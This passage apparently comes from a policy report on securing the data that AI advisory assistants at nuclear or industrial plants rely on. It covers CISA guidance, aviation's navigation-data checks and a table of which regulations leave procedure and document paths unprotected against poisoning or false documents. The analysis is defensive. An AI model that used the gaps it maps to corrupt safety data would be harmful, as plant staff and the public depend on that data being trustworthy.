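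For human oversight, CISA suggests passing AI recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. That process works for maintenance but is too slow for emergency advice. CISA also advises logging the AI under its own identity, so investigators can tell its actions from a person's. It recommends that contracts require suppliers to report any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and that the operator control when AI features are on or off. The NSA (2025) reduced the advice to six points when it announced the guide, one of which is to adopt AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

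CISA wants plants to set thresholds at which they return to ordinary automation or manual work, and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their safety procedures. A threshold based on the AI's performance would catch a model that is getting worse but not the false 5%, because the assistant would answer as quickly and fluently as ever. A plant should therefore add triggers based on the data, such as a failed signature check. For recovery, the April guide calls for a full backup immediately before and after every configuration change, and warns against using the historian as a substitute for proper backups.

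The guides cover training data, sensor data and networks in some detail, but they leave most of the work on procedures to the plant, including how to keep each caution with the step it applies to.

### Aviation regulates the data

A modern airliner follows routes and approaches stored in a navigation database, which holds the positions of runways, radio beacons and other points. If a runway's coordinates are wrong, the flight computer can guide the aircraft to the wrong place even if it is working correctly. Aviation regulators therefore control how organisations produce and handle the data, as well as how the computer works.

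The International Civil Aviation Organization classifies each type of data by the harm a corrupted value could cause. Its traditional targets allow undetected corruption in 1 of 1,000 routine items, 1 of 100,000 essential items and 1 of 100 million critical items. Critical items include the position of a runway's threshold, where the landing area begins.

DO-200B, which is published in Europe as ED-76A, sets out how organisations should process the data. Each user first specifies the accuracy, resolution, level of assurance, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format that it needs. The data then pass through a chain of checks:

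1. A surveyor measures the runway, and the national information service checks and publishes the result with an effective date, usually on a 28-day cycle.
2. A data supplier adds it to a worldwide database and checks it against the published source and related values. If the coordinates of the two runway ends are 2,700 metres apart but the published length is 3,000, something is wrong.
3. A second supplier or the equipment maker converts the database for a particular flight computer and checks that the conversion lost nothing.
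4. The airline confirms that it has the right database for the aircraft and loads it, and the crew checks that it is current.

Regulators can approve the suppliers in steps 2 and 3. Someone who finds an error has to report it to the source and warn affected users, because correcting it silently would leave everyone else with the false value.

The chain has two weaknesses as a model for resisting tampering. First, it was built mainly to catch mistakes. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random change in 4.3 billion, but detecting deliberate changes requires digital signatures. A separate EU rule, Part-IS, has required most aviation organisations to manage information-security risks since February 2026. Second, the chain doesn't protect live sensor data, so an aircraft with a correct database can still get lost if someone broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals.

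The European Commission must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. This requirement concerns the AI itself and does not change the rules for navigation data.

### Would it work for procedures and documents?

Most of the chain would transfer to controlled procedures, but less of it to a general document store:

| Aviation practice | Controlled procedures | Document store |
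|---|---|---|
| One authority publishes each value | Yes, the plant approves the master | Often not, since manuals, reports and notes may disagree |
| Users state the quality they need | Possible for each limit and step | Hard, because nobody knows what someone will ask |
| Related values expose errors | Yes, for example a 48-bar limit for pipes rated at 42 bar | Sometimes, if an engineer links the documents |
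| Each conversion gets its own check | Yes, by comparing extracted text with the master | Yes, but old scans cause many false differences |
| Regulators can approve suppliers | The plant already controls its own writers | Manufacturers have no comparable approval for the data in their manuals |
| Data take effect on set dates | Yes, apart from urgent temporary changes | Reports arrive at any time |

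If the 1,200 procedures averaged 36 steps each, they would contain 43,200 steps. Aviation's routine target would allow about 43 corrupted steps, the essential target less than one and the critical target 0.0004. A plant couldn't demonstrate the critical target by testing, because it would need about 300 million trials without a failure, so it would have to rely on well-designed checks, as aviation does. These figures describe accidental corruption and can't predict what a determined intruder would achieve.

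Cost is a bigger obstacle for the document store. The cost of checking one runway coordinate is spread over thousands of flights, while the torque for a bolt in an unusual pump may matter to only one plant. Plants with the same reactor design could share some of the checking, but an error in the shared data would then reach all of them.

A more realistic approach would be to apply the aviation model only to the values in the documents. If each of the 2,000 documents that affect emergency advice contains five important values, the plant would have a register of 10,000 entries, each with a source, unit, effective date and approver. At 15 minutes per entry, this would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. The assistant could then take numbers only from the register and use the documents for explanation. Procedures would still need protection as complete texts, because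 cautions and the order of steps don't fit into the register.

### Comparison of the rules

The last column gives the data path with the weakest coverage when a facility uses an advisory assistant like the one in the example.

| Regime | What brings data into scope | What the facility or supplier must do | Path left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guidance | Support for a plant function, or information whose alteration could compromise nuclear security | Assign security levels and zones, if national rules adopt the guidance | None by definition, but staff may overlook documents that aren't secret |
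| IEC 62645 | Use in a plant's control or electrical systems | Protect each system according to its security degree | Documents and extracted procedures on the office network |
| Three-regulator principles | Use in a nuclear AI system | Nothing compulsory | None in principle, but no path has binding protection |
| CIP standards | Harm to the grid within 15 minutes | Control access and software, and protect live data between control centres | Documents and procedures, along with readings between substations and control centres |
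| IEC 62443 | The owner's choice of boundary | Meet integrity requirements for the chosen security level | Any path outside the boundary, usually documents |
| NIS2 | Use by a covered company for its operations or services | Take proportionate measures and report significant incidents | None, but it prescribes no specific protection for any path |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Use in a high-risk AI system, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Resist attacks, including data poisoning | All three if the assistant isn't high-risk, otherwise mainly false documents |
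| US and multinational guidance | Use by an organisation that chooses to follow it | Nothing compulsory | Procedures, which get little specific advice |
| DO-200B/ED-76A | Use in an aircraft's navigation database or similar aeronautical data | Check quality and traceability at every handover | Live sensor readings |
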